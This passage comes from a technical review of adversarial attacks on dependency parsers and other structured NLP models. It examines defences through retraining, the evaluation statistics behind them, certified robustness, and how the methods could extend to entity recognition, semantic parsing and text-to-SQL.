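| News sentences: B and C agree, A differs | 3.39 | 0.010 |

If the two sources were equally useful, a difference this large would appear in about 2.4% of such experiments for the first comparison and 1% for the second. Doubling these p-values to allow for two tests still leaves both below the usual 5% threshold, though the first is only just below it, at 4.8%.

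The paper plots the averages without printing them, but the t-values give a rough idea of the differences. With five runs on each side and a standard deviation of s,

difference = t × s × √(2/5)

With s = 0.06, this gives about 0.11 and 0.13 points. The single runs in the earlier table differ by 0.12 and 0.17, so they weren't unusually lucky.

Han and colleagues report significance tests against only the two news controls, not against the unretrained parser or the gradient attack's sentences, which trail the attacker's by 0.09 points. They drew new news sentences for each seed, but the attacker's 2,000 sentences all came from a single trained attacker. Training is unstable enough that a second attacker might produce more or less useful sentences, and the tests don't account for that variation. For tagging, Han and colleagues report p = 0.027 but don't make clear what they compared the retrained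 tagger with.

For *SHARP*, Zhang and colleagues compared the retrained parser with the original by repeatedly resampling the test sentences, which gave p = 0.000016. This is good evidence that the retrained parser was better than that particular original, but the test doesn't account for variation between random seeds. The gain of 0.16 points is only about twice the standard deviation between single runs, and they didn't run a news control.

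### Wrong labels

Parsers can agree on a wrong tree. In the experiment by Weiss and colleagues, the agreed trees had a UAS of 97.26%. At that rate, a 15-word sentence has 0.41 wrong heads on average, and if each faulty tree has two wrong heads, about one tree in five is faulty. Requiring A to differ can raise this share, as in the example above.

Retraining on such a tree teaches A a mistake that B and C share, even if A was right before. The attacker's reward also favours such shared mistakes, so wrong labels may be common among the 2,000 sentences. Han and colleagues don't report that anyone checked the labels.

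Other projects limit the damage by giving automatic labels less weight. *A\* CCG Parsing with a Supertag and Dependency Factored Model* (2017) describes a parser trained on 1.7 million agreed sentences and 15 copies of the annotated data. Each agreed sentence counted 0.4 times as much as one copy of an annotated sentence. The roughly 40,000 annotated sentences therefore had a total weight of about 600,000, compared with 680,000 for the agreed sentences. Han and colleagues' sentences made up only 4.8% of the mixed data, which limits both the harm from wrong labels and the benefit from correct ones.

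A large share of adversarial examples can hurt the model even when their labels are correct. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports training a small language model to ignore misleading sentences added to a passage. Mixtures with 10% or 20% adversarial examples worked best. At 30% and above, performance collapsed, apparently because the model learned quirks of that one attack. *SHARP*'s 8,000 sentences made up 17% of its training mixture. The safe share could differ for a parser, and neither parsing paper tested several proportions.

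### Sentences that drift

*SHARP* provides the clearest case of retraining making a parser less accurate. The parser's UAS was 95.37% before retraining, and it rose to 95.53% when Zhang and colleagues retrained the parser on sentences found with a search objective that included BERTScore, the meaning term. When they removed BERTScore from the objective and retrained on the resulting sentences, UAS was 94.57%. This is 0.8 points below the score before retraining, or about 450 words on the test set, and the drop is five times the gain with BERTScore. Variation between seeds is far too small to explain it.

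The result is surprising because, in the earlier comparison, removing the term barely lowered the average BERTScore and raised perplexity only modestly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sentence quality matters for retraining, but they don't show which sentences caused the harm. A minority of sentences could have drifted very far from the originals without changing the averages much.

The labels come from B and C, not from the original sentence, so the meaning term probably helps indirectly, by keeping the search close to sentences that B and C can parse. Without it, the search may find more strings that have no sensible structure but on which B and C happen to agree. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many examples passed the filter in this experiment, so the two training sets may have differed in size as well as quality.

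Drift causes a different problem when the defender keeps the old label, which may no longer fit the new sentence. Huang, Li and colleagues studied models that translate questions into logical formulas in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021). They rewrote training questions automatically and kept the original formulas without checking that the meaning had stayed the same. On questions about flights, adding examples with replaced content words lowered one model's clean accuracy from 86.2% to 62.6% but raised another's from 79.9% to 85.6%. The extra examples did not consistently improve clean accuracy across all their datasets and models. Labelling each new sentence afresh, as Han and colleagues do, avoids outdated labels but depends on B and C being right.

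### Training on shifted word vectors

A defender can avoid new sentences altogether by shifting the word vectors during training. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, applied this method, which Miyato and colleagues had used for text classifiers, to a tagger of the same type as Han and colleagues' victim. At each training step, they compute the shift r with the gradient formula given earlier, and the tagger learns from the original and shifted vectors together by lowering

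½ L(s, y) + ½ L(s + r, y)

Here L is the tagger's loss, s holds the vectors of the sentence's words and characters, and y is the correct tag sequence, which is the same in both terms. On the Penn Treebank, the shift was about 1% of the length of s, so the input stayed close to the original words and their tags still applied. Yasunaga and colleagues warn that a shift as long as s could change the meaning. Because the shift is small and no word changes, this method needs no reference taggers, attacker or filter.

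Yasunaga and colleagues' method raised accuracy on the Penn Treebank from 97.54% to 97.58%, or about 52 more correctly tagged words. They ran the experiment three times and found the difference statistically significant. Han and colleagues' gain of 0.13 points was about three times as large, but they also changed the learning rate. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues compared their examples with Yasunaga and colleagues' method.

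The improvement was uneven. For words that appeared between 1 and 10 times in the training data, accuracy rose from 95.36% to 95.52%. For unseen words it fell from 92.25% to 92.01%, although accuracy on the words next to them rose from 97.76% to 98.06%. This suggests that the tagger became less easily misled by an unfamiliar word nearby, but no better at tagging the unfamiliar word itself. The method also improved accuracy in all 27 languages tested, by an average of 0.35 points in those with little training data and 0.20 points in the others.

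The same kind of shift also gives small gains with pretrained language models. Chen, Lv and Su (2025), in *RanAT4BIE*, used it to train PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical text, to find names of diseases and other terms. On one disease dataset, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed names and false alarms, rose from 87.82% to 88.67%. On three other naming datasets, the gains were about 0.3 points. They calculate that the extra pass doubles the computation of each training step. Applying the shift to a random half of the batches took a quarter less computation than applying it to all of them and worked about as well.

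Small shifts can still reduce clean accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on flight questions, the same method raised one model's clean accuracy from 73.9% to 81.0% but lowered another's from 86.2% to 79.8%. Keeping every original word and label prevents the labelling errors of Han and colleagues' method, but a defender still has to check the retrained model on ordinary sentences.

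## Testing whether the retrained model is more robust

Retraining on the attacker's sentences slightly raised the victim parser's accuracy on ordinary newspaper sentences, but a parser can improve on these and still be just as easy to fool. Testing whether it is more robust therefore requires attacking the retrained parser.

### Why old adversarial examples are a weak test

Almost any retraining looks like a defence if the retrained parser is tested on saved sentences that fooled the original, which is the easiest test to run. In the transfer test by Wang and colleagues, the attack's success rate dropped by about 10 points against a copy of the parser trained with a different random seed and no defence.

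A search such as *SHARP* adapts to a retrained parser because it queries that parser at every step. The attacker of Han and colleagues generates sentences without querying the victim parser, so if it always outputs its most probable sentence, running it again after retraining produces the same sentences as before. Adapting it to the retrained parser would require another round of reinforcement learning with that parser in the reward, and the first round took about 18 hours.

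### One sentence in fifty

Han and colleagues repeated their human evaluation on the retrained parser. The share of words with a wrong head fell from 18.3% to 17.0%, and the number of sentences with an error fell from 36 to 35 out of 50 (72% to 70%).

The paper doesn't say whether the attacker was retrained before this test. If it wasn't, the test was about as easy as possible, because the parser had just trained on 2,000 sentences from the same attacker. Even so, the parser gained only one sentence.

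They nevertheless report that the improvement is highly significant, with p-values of 5.42 × 10⁻²⁰ for words and 3.39 × 10⁻²¹ for sentences. They used a one-tailed sign test, which counts how many comparisons favour each side, ignores ties, and gives the probability that a fair coin would favour one side at least that strongly. If both parsers were tested on the same 50 sentences, a net gain of one sentence means that k + 1 sentences improved and k got worse. A fair coin gives at least k + 1 heads in 2k + 1 tosses exactly half the time, so the p-value is 0.5 for any k.

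Even if all 50 sentences had improved, the test's p-value could not have been lower than 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Counting words instead of sentences doesn't help, because a fall of 1.3 points corresponds to a net gain of only about 16 words.

The two published values equal 2⁻⁶⁴ and 2⁻⁶⁸, which is what a sign test gives for 64 and 68 comparisons that all favour the same side. The likely source of these comparisons is the procedure that Han and colleagues cite, from Chollampatt, Wang and Ng (2019), in *Cross-Sentence Grammatical Error Correction*, who combined the sign test with bootstrap resampling on 100 samples. In a bootstrap, a program draws a new set of 50 sentences from the original 50, putting each one back before the next draw. If only one sentence had changed, a resample would include it with probability

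1 − (49/50)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

About 64 of 100 resamples would then favour the retrained parser, and the rest would be ties. A sign test that treats those 64 as independent gives a p-value of 2⁻⁶⁴, even though all the resamples reuse the same 50 sentences. Drawing 200 resamples would roughly square the p-value without any new annotated sentences.

This is a reconstruction, and it is odd in that, for the word-level value, all the improvement would have to come from a single sentence, presumably a long one. But it explains both numbers, which no correct use of the test on this sample could produce.

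Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure to compute the p-value for *SHARP*'s gain in clean accuracy, 1.61 × 10⁻⁵, so it probably has the same problem. A sign test gives exactly this value when one side wins 71 of 100 comparisons. If the comparisons were resamples, the retrained parser lost in 29 of them, and the evidence for the gain is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

### A fresh search

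Zhang and colleagues ran a new attack on their retrained parser, using *SHARP* on 300 development sentences, and counted the words on which the parser's output differed from that of the reference parsers.

| Taken as correct | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-pointer parser | 36.6% | 32.3% |
| BiST | 38.7% | 35.0% |
| Words on which both agree | 32.8% | 28.0% |

Retraining on about 8,000 examples removed roughly one error in seven, a modest improvement, and the search still found errors on 28% of the words. Zhang and colleagues don't report how fluent the new adversarial sentences were. If reaching that rate took stranger sentences than before, the parser improved by more than the table shows. They also tested only one retrained parser, and only against the attack that had supplied its training examples.

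### Attacks the parser didn't train on

Zheng and colleagues altered a random half of the training sentences with either their black-box or their white-box attack, added the altered sentences to the original data and retrained the parsers. They then tested each parser against both attacks. The table shows the UAS for two versions of the biaffine parser.

| Parser and test | Original | Retrained on black-box examples | Retrained on white-box examples |
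|---|---|---|---|
| Words, ordinary sentences | 95.52 | 95.59 | 95.16 |
| Words, black-box attack | 88.69 | 90.03 | 89.98 |
| Words, white-box attack | 80.35 | 80.82 | 88.87 |
| Characters, ordinary sentences | 95.73 | 95.55 | 95.34 |
| Characters, black-box attack | 85.89 | 92.93 | 89.89 |
| Characters, white-box attack | 83.25 | 84.10 | 86.56 |

For the parser that reads words, black-box training gave almost no protection against the white-box attack. White-box training removed 43% of the errors under that attack, and it protected against the black-box attack about as well as black-box training did. It lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences by 0.36 points, which is about 200 more wrong heads in the test set.

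A single test can overstate how much more robust the parser has become, as the character version shows. Black-box training halved the parser's errors under the black-box attack, from 14.1% to 7.1% of words, but under the white-box attack they fell only from 16.8% to 15.9%.

The retraining experiments with Han and colleagues' attacker and with *SHARP* each used the same attack for training and testing, so their gains may be just as narrow. If the defender can use only one source of examples, these results suggest using the strongest attack available, though two attacks by the same team are a small sample. Both attacks only replace words, so neither tests insertions or changes of word order.

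Zheng and colleagues don't explicitly say that they generated new examples against each retrained parser, but the figure of 80.82 suggests they did. If they had reused sentences chosen for the original parser, many of those attacks should have failed on the retrained one just because its parameters were different.

Some of the white-box gain may also come from the parser keeping its old output when the correct structure has changed. Annotators found that the white-box attack had changed the correct structure in 20% of the sentences they checked. If the retraining kept the old trees as labels, the parser learned to ignore some of these changes, and a test scored against the old trees would count the resulting errors as correct.

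### Retraining on the whole treebank

Zheng and colleagues stopped at half the training data because other researchers had found that too many adversarial examples lower clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspected that the quality of the examples was to blame. They altered every training sentence with their stricter attack and retrained parsers on increasing shares of the altered sentences. For most parsers, robustness stopped improving when the share reached between 50% and 70%.

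The table shows biaffine parsers retrained on all the examples. All the sources of word vectors except GloVe are pretrained language models. An attack succeeds if it lowers a sentence's LAS.

| Source of word vectors | Attack success, before | After | Clean LAS, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 55.3% | 38.5% | 93.49 | 93.45 |
| ELMo | 47.5% | 33.2% | 94.51 | 94.37 |
| ELECTRA | 50.6% | 33.4% | 95.38 | 95.23 |
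| RoBERTa | 46.1% | 29.5% | 95.41 | 95.30 |

Attack success fell by 14 to 17 points, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.15 points. Results for the stack-pointer parser were similar. Han and colleagues found a drop of only 2 points in their human check, probably in part because they added 2,000 training examples, while Wang and colleagues added almost 40,000.

The attack success rates after retraining overstate the parser's remaining weakness. Annotators judged that this attack changed the correct tree in 15% of sentences. A perfect parser would change its tree for those sentences, and the test would count each change as a successful attack. So the lowest success rate a parser could reach without ignoring meaningful edits is nearer 15% than zero.

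Vocabulary may account for part of the improvement. Even without retraining, the attack's success rate against the GloVe parser fell by about 10 points when it couldn't use replacement words the parser had never seen in training. The adversarial training examples take their replacements from the same four sources as the test attack, so retraining introduces the parser to many of those words. Repeating the test with only words from the original training set would show how much of the gain comes from familiarity with the new words. Wang and colleagues don't report this test, and they didn't try the retrained parsers against any other attack.

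### Transfer and ensembles

Wang and colleagues also ran their transfer tests, which try examples made for one parser on another, on biaffine parsers with pretrained vectors. The table shows how often each set of examples succeeded against a copy of the parser trained with a new seed, a stack-pointer parser with vectors from the same source, and biaffine parsers with vectors from other sources.

| Made against | Same parser | New seed | Stack-pointer | Other vectors |
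|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 55.3% | 45.0% | 40.3% | 25.2–27.7% |
| ELMo | 47.5% | 36.3% | 35.6% | 27.2–29.6% |
| ELECTRA | 50.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% | 27.1–29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 46.1% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 25.5–29.8% |

Changing the source of the vectors protects a parser far more than changing the parsing method. The rates in the last column may not reflect any shared weakness, because replacing two or three words will sometimes change a parser's output whichever words the attack chooses, and some of these edits also changed the correct tree. A control with randomly chosen replacements would have shown the baseline rate.

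If different parsers fail on different sentences, combining them should help. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that several parsers gave to each possible head. For example, if an edit leads one parser to give the correct head a probability of 0.4 and a wrong head 0.6, while a parser with other word vectors gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45. The combined parser therefore chooses the correct head.

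The gain was small in practice. Adding GloVe, ELMo and ELECTRA parsers one at a time to the RoBERTa parser lowered the attack's success rate from 46.1% to 43.8%, 42.5% and 41.5%, and raised clean LAS from 95.41 to 95.63. Retraining the RoBERTa parser alone had lowered the success rate to 29.5%, and it requires running only one parser instead of four. Combining copies of the same parser trained with different seeds also helped in almost every case, though least for RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

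The weak result is less surprising if the attack could query the ensemble, because it could then search for words that make the averaged prediction worse. Wang and colleagues expect ensembles to be more robust to new attacks because ensembles aren't tuned to a known one. That is reasonable, but they tested ensembles only against their own attack. They also don't report results for an ensemble of retrained parsers, which would be the obvious next step.

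### Part-of-speech tags as input

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the biaffine parser was more robust when it read part-of-speech tags along with the words. Under the white-box attack, its UAS was 83.75% with tags and 80.35% without. After white-box retraining, the gap was smaller, with a UAS of 90.32% with tags and 88.87% without. Zheng and colleagues say the tags probably helped because the attack is designed to preserve parts of speech, so the tags stay mostly correct.

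Misspellings remove that advantage. In *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023) misspelt a growing share of the content words in 14 treebanks, each in a different language, by dropping, adding, swapping or replacing one letter per word. They ran a tagger on the misspelt text and gave its tags to the parser. The table shows the biaffine parser's average LAS.

| Parser's input | No misspellings | Every content word misspelt |
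|---|---|---|
| Words only | 79.35 | 70.59 |
| Words and tags | 77.44 | 59.23 |
| Words and tags predicted from the clean text | 77.44 | 72.45 |

The tagger's accuracy fell from 90% to 77%, and its errors hurt the parser, which lost twice as many points with tags as without them. Training on correct tags may have made this worse by teaching the parser to rely on them. A transition-based parser's performance also declined faster with tags. Only a weaker type of parser, which predicts the tree as a sequence of labels, sometimes benefited from them.

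In the last row, an idealised case where misspellings can't affect the tagger, tags help the parser once the text contains enough errors. So tags protect a parser only against attacks that don't change the tags, and Han and colleagues' attacker can also be trained to fool a tagger.

### What a guarantee would cover

All these tests have the same limit: a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a specified kind can change the output by more than a specified amount. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, developed one for models with structured outputs. It promises that

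d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ ε₂ for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε₁

Here x is the input as a list of real numbers, f̄ is a smoothed version of the model, and d is a distance between two outputs. For parse trees, d could be the number of words whose heads differ between the two trees.

To smooth the model, a program adds random noise to the input many times and runs the original model on each noisy copy. It then looks for the smallest ball in output space that contains at least half of the results, and returns its centre. An attacker can't move the centre far without moving most of the noisy outputs.

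Let R be a radius such that the ball of radius R around f̄(x) still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed change to x. The smallest ball for a changed input x′ contains at least half of the same outputs, so the two balls share at least one output. That output is at most R from both f̄(x) and f̄(x′), so f̄(x) and f̄(x′) are at most 2R apart.

Finding the exact centre is slow, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the bound to 3R. If the allowed change equals the standard deviation of the noise, R must cover about 87% of the noisy outputs under their settings. For example, if 87% of a parser's noisy trees differed from the central tree in at most two heads, the certificate would guarantee with 99% confidence that no allowed change could alter more than six heads.

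Kumar and Goldstein tested the method only on images. For a face detector, they could guarantee that the box around a face would overlap its original position by at least 80%. Certifying one input took one to three minutes.

This guarantee doesn't suit word edits to a parser's input. Inserting or deleting a word changes the length of the input, so the distance between x and x′ is undefined. Replacing a word keeps the length but is rarely a small change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, *am* and *fire* were 1.22 apart. To certify a change that large, the program would have to add noise on a similar scale to every word. Many of the vectors would then be closer to other words than to their own, and the parser would be reading something close to a random sentence. Kumar and Goldstein say their method could be adapted to other kinds of change, but that would need a different kind of noise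 and a new bound.

### Certificates for word substitution

Researchers have certified text classifiers against whole-word changes. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word in a text with a similar one. If each of 24 words has eight alternatives, there are 9²⁴ versions, or about 8 × 10²², which is far too many to test. Their training method calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every version, and minimises the worst case. On film reviews, their models were 75% accurate under attack, compared with 35% for models trained on extra altered examples and 8% for normally trained models.

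Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound how fast the output can change. If δ is the change to the word vectors, output i can move by at most

Σ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

where M holds upper limits on the first derivatives and T on the second. The term with M comes from an earlier method, in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025). Training penalises large values of both. The experiments cover two kinds of text classifier, with up to eight alternatives per word, and don't allow insertions or deletions.

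The headline figure of 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", on a set of questions sorted by topic, is the model's accuracy under one existing attack on 1,000 texts that it had already classified correctly. It is not the share of texts for which robustness was proved, as "certified" suggests. The same model classified only 63.3% of ordinary texts correctly, so about 57% of all texts would be both correctly classified and resistant to that attack.

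For large language models used as classifiers, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, replace a random selection of words with synonyms many times and take a majority vote. If a text has n words and each version keeps s of them, changing d words can shift the probability of any label by at most γΔ, where

Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n, so Δ is the chance that a version keeps at least one of the changed words. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the synonyms preserve meaning. The winning label is safe if it leads every other label by more than 2γΔ.

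In the cautious case, γ = 1, Δ for one changed word is s/n, the share of words kept. If each version keeps half the words, the winning label needs a lead of more than 100 points, which is impossible, so the program has to replace more than half the text to guarantee anything. If each version keeps two words out of 20, the required lead is more than 20 points for one changed word and more than 89 points for five. A film review can still be recognisably positive after that many words are replaced, but few parse trees would remain intact. *CluCERT* also deletes the less informative words first, which is a problem for a parser because it has to attach every word.

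A parser could in principle have a certificate for each word's head, but the uncertainty adds up across the sentence. By a simple calculation, being 95% sure of all 24 heads in a sentence requires 99.8% confidence in each. Kumar and Goldstein describe the same difficulty for methods that certify an image pixel by pixel. The bounds in *S-GBT* look more adaptable, because limits on how far each arc score can move could be combined with the parser's margin to certify the whole tree, though Bouri and colleagues don't attempt this.

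Certificates also depend on a list of allowed edits. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, point out that defenders usually don't know which substitutions an attacker will use. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification, cites evidence that models trained to withstand word substitution still fail when the syntax changes. For a parser, the list must leave out edits that change the correct tree. For example, replacing *from* with *of* can change the correct attachment, so a parser proven never to change its output after that edit would sometimes get the attachment wrong.

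### A protocol for a better test

Someone repeating Han and colleagues' defence could test it as follows:

1. Retrain the parser with five random seeds on the mixed data, and with five more on the original data alone at the same learning rate. The second group shows how much changes without any adversarial examples.
2. Train a new attacker against each of the ten parsers. At 18 hours each, this takes about 180 hours. The original attacker's sentences are still worth replaying, because the gap between old and new attacks shows how much of the apparent defence is specific to the old attacker.
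3. Run attacks that contributed nothing to the training data. *SHARP* and white-box word substitution are both suitable, and so is removing the punctuation, which needs no attacker.
4. Test the parser on pairs such as *talks with local US commanders* and *talks with great urgency*, where the correct attachment changes. A parser that resists attacks by ignoring edits will do worse here.
5. Have trained people annotate a random sample of the new adversarial sentences without seeing any parser's output. They should also mark sentences that are ungrammatical or have more than one valid tree.
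6. Calculate uncertainty from the number of sentences and seeds, not from the number of resamples. With separate samples for the two groups, detecting a true fall from 72% to 62% of sentences would take about 340 sentences per group, and a fall from 72% to 70% would take about 8,000.

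## Applying the method to other structured tasks

Han and colleagues say that their method extends to translation, semantic parsing and other structured tasks, but they tested it only on parsing and tagging. Each new task needs its own measure f of the similarity between two outputs, two reference models that work differently, and a rule for when two outputs count as the same. The studies below measured how models for such tasks respond to edited inputs, but none trained an attacker on the agreement of two reference models, so the reward designs suggested here are untested.

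### Named entity recognition

An entity recogniser finds the names in a text and gives each a type. For *Maria Rossi joined the University of Ferrara*, it should return *Maria Rossi* as a person and *University of Ferrara* as an organisation. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction*, use the standard rule that an entity is correct only if its boundaries and type are both right. The same rule gives a natural similarity, the F1 score between two outputs:

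f(A, B) = 2 × (entities that A and B share) / (entities in A + entities in B)

Suppose B and C return both names correctly, but A returns *Maria Rossi* as a person and only the *Ferrara* part of the second name, labeled as a location. A shares one entity with each reference, so f is 2/4 = 0.5 for each. The agreement score is then −0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0, up from −1 when all three agree.

Comparing tags word by word would work less well, because most words aren't part of a name. If a 24-word sentence has one two-word name and the victim misses it, F1 falls to zero, but the victim still matches the references on 22 words, or 92%.

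If no model finds a name, the F1 formula gives 0/0. A program that treats this as 0 gives an agreement score of 0, the same as for the error on *Ferrara*, so the attacker could earn the same reward by deleting every name. Setting f to 1 when both outputs are empty prevents this. The references also need to follow the same annotation guidelines, since a model that includes *the* in *the University of Ferrara* would disagree with one that doesn't.

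Zhu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 sentences, using five kinds of edit. GPT-4 replaced names with others of the same type, changed the surrounding words or added material. Simple rules introduced typos or removed capital letters. People checked the edits. The table shows F1 for four models: Stanza, a conventional tool; KnowCoder, a language model fine-tuned for extraction; and two general language models prompted with ten worked examples.

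| Model | Unedited | Names replaced | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | 80.7 | 70.1 | 51.1 |
| KnowCoder-7B | 87.4 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 60.6 | 57.5 | 33.4 |

These results affect the choice of references. Removing capitals from one set of news sentences lowered Stanza's score by 69 points, but lowered the score of InstructUIE, a fine-tuned language model, by only 3. If Stanza were a reference, an attacker that learned to write in lowercase would mostly break the reference. The prompted models also seem to be weak references, although some of their low scores may come from not following each dataset's conventions.

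Zhu and colleagues also retrained KnowCoder on edited training sentences. This raised its F1 on test sentences with replaced names from 73.8 to 81.3, but the training and test sets had the same kinds of edits. On sentences from another dataset, retraining on all the edited sentences lowered F1 from 64.9 to 62.8, while retraining on only the 15% with the highest loss raised it to 67.2. This selection resembles Han and colleagues' rule of keeping only sentences on which the victim differs from the references. The result suggests that a small set of hard examples can help more than a large mixed one.

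### When people relabel the edited text

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) allowed edits that change the correct answer, as Han and colleagues do, but had people supply the new answer. GPT-4o made 17 kinds of edit, from misspellings to negation. For the classification tasks, which include entity recognition, four annotators per example checked that the text was fluent and had the intended edit. Annotators then labelled the text without seeing the original label. About 100 examples of each kind of edit remained per task.

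Their score is

U = (100/N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

where oᵢ and mᵢ measure how correct the model is on example i before and after the edit. The score counts improvements as well as losses. If 15 of 100 answers become right and 10 become wrong, U is 25% even though accuracy has risen.

This matters for the largest effect in entity recognition, an average U of 25.8% from replacing names and cultural terms with ones from regions rare in training data. In most cases, the models found the new names more easily. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that replacing names lowered F1. The datasets and replacement names differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that unfamiliar names are harder to recognize.

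Otmakhova and colleagues also tested coreference, the task of working out what a pronoun refers to. The table compares the two tasks.

| Edit | Entities, average of 8 models | Coreference, average of 8 models | Coreference, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 11.5% | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| Active to passive | 7.7% | 26.2% | 9.5% |
| Negation | 7.4% | 24.4% | 22.4% |

Attackers trained on the two tasks would therefore probably learn different edits. For entities, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average U, 13.0%, compared with 7.4% for the much older BERT. R1 scored between 8% and 15% on every edit except the regional one. Random variation between runs could also produce this pattern. Running each model twice on the unedited text would show how much of U comes from chance.

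The coreference examples offer only two candidates for each pronoun, so three models can't all give different answers. An attacker therefore can't earn a reward by making them all disagree. The agreement score is 1 if A alone differs and −1 otherwise. A system that groups every mention in a document would need a measure of similarity between groupings, and an attacker could again earn a reward by making all three models disagree.

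Keeping the old labels takes less work, but they can become wrong even when the edits are careful. *ARBITRA* (2026) tests models that extract hacking techniques from security reports. One of its edits adds a plausible statement that the attackers used a technique missing from the correct labels, but the labels stay the same. A model that extracts the added technique loses points, even though the edited report says the attackers used it.

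### Semantic parsing with the meaning held fixed

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a logical form, a formal query that a program can run. In an early study of attacks on these parsers, Huang and colleagues allowed only edits that preserve the sentence's meaning, so the original logical form stays correct. They argue that adversarial examples aren't well defined for other edits, a problem that Han and colleagues' reference models are meant to solve.

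Huang and colleagues edited questions by inserting, deleting and replacing words, translating the questions into another language and back, and changing their word order. For the riskier edits, they kept an example only if at least two of three crowd workers said the meaning was the same. They kept 83% of content-word replacements, 82% of back-translations and 61% of reorderings. An attacker that reordered questions and reused their original labels without this check would mislabel many examples.

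The table shows results for the most accurate of three parsers on ATIS, a set of questions about flights. Each row gives the parser's accuracy on the edited questions and on their originals.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a function word | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Replace content words | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Translate and back | 86.6% | 63.3% |
| Reorder | 87.0% | 52.1% |

Another parser, described in *Exploiting Rich Syntactic Information for Semantic Parsing with Graph-to-Sequence Model* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2018), lost much less accuracy on back-translated ATIS questions, 94% of which kept their meaning. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it used only word order, and by 2.5 points when it also used dependency and phrase-structure trees. Syntax helped here, but a semantic parser that relies on dependency trees could also inherit the errors that Han and colleagues' attacker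 causes in those trees.

In Huang and colleagues' results, more than half of the adversarial examples on ATIS caused all three parsers to fail, compared with less than a quarter on a set of questions about job listings. Parsers that share as many failures as these did on ATIS could be poor references for one another, although failing on the same question doesn't mean returning the same wrong form.

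Accuracy in this study meant an exact match with the correct form, which is too strict. For a question about jobs that involve SQL, two parsers returned the correct form with one condition repeated. The repetition doesn't change the meaning, but both outputs counted as errors. For a question about a flight "and fare", all three parsers included the fare, but the printed correct answer omits it.

### Comparing SQL queries by running them

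Text-to-SQL is semantic parsing into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Two different queries can do the same job. To find the best-paid employee, a model could write either of these:

- `SELECT name FROM staff ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1`
- `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM staff)`

A text comparison would count the two queries as different. But they return the same name when run on a database where one person earns the most, so f can be 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, notes that this measure, called execution accuracy, captures equivalence better than exact match.

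*SQLStructEval* (2026) tested models on paraphrases of 200 questions. For 180 of them, at least one paraphrase changed the query structure that GPT-5-mini produced most often. GPT-5-mini produced an average of about 13 distinct structures per question, compared with 1.5 for Gemini-3-Pro. An attacker rewarded for changing GPT-5-mini's query structure could therefore succeed on most questions by rewording them, whether or not the answers changed.

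Execution can also make different queries look the same. If two employees share the top salary, the first query above returns one name and the second returns both, but on a database without ties their results match. Empty results are a bigger problem. If the attacker misspells *Toronto* as *Torotno*, B and C may both search for the misspelt city and find nothing, so their results match. If A corrects the spelling and returns the right flights, the attacker gets full credit for an error A didn't make. Comparing the queries on several databases with the same columns but different rows would expose ties, and the reward could ignore questions for which B and C both return nothing.

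An all-or-nothing f also brings back the sparse rewards that made earlier attackers hard to train. Setting f to the share of matching rows would give partial credit, but a query that selects the wrong column would still usually score zero.

Text-to-SQL researchers have other ways to know the correct answer. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, generate paraphrases from the correct query and the database's structure, so each new question should have the same answer as the original. The survey reports that accuracy on these paraphrases fell by about 10 percentage points for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *SQLMorph* (2026) starts from the query and joins more tables to it, which lowered the execution accuracy of leading systems by up to 20%. The new queries are harder, so the drop doesn't show that the systems fail on questions as easy as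 the originals. But the approach suggests an alternative to reference models, which is to change the structure first and then write a sentence to match.

The text-to-SQL attack by Wang and colleagues also keeps the original result as the correct answer, so it depends on the language model that checks each rewrite. That checker agreed with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 89.3% of 100 cases. GPT-5.1 then rejected about 7% of 2,000 rewrites that the checker had accepted.

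Even a 7% rate of invalid rewrites can matter, because a rewrite that changes the correct answer will usually look like a failure by the victim model. Against Google's Gemma-3, the attack made one distinct discovery per 5.08 attempts, or about 20 per 100. If all 7 invalid rewrites in every 100 counted as failures, they could account for about a third of those discoveries.

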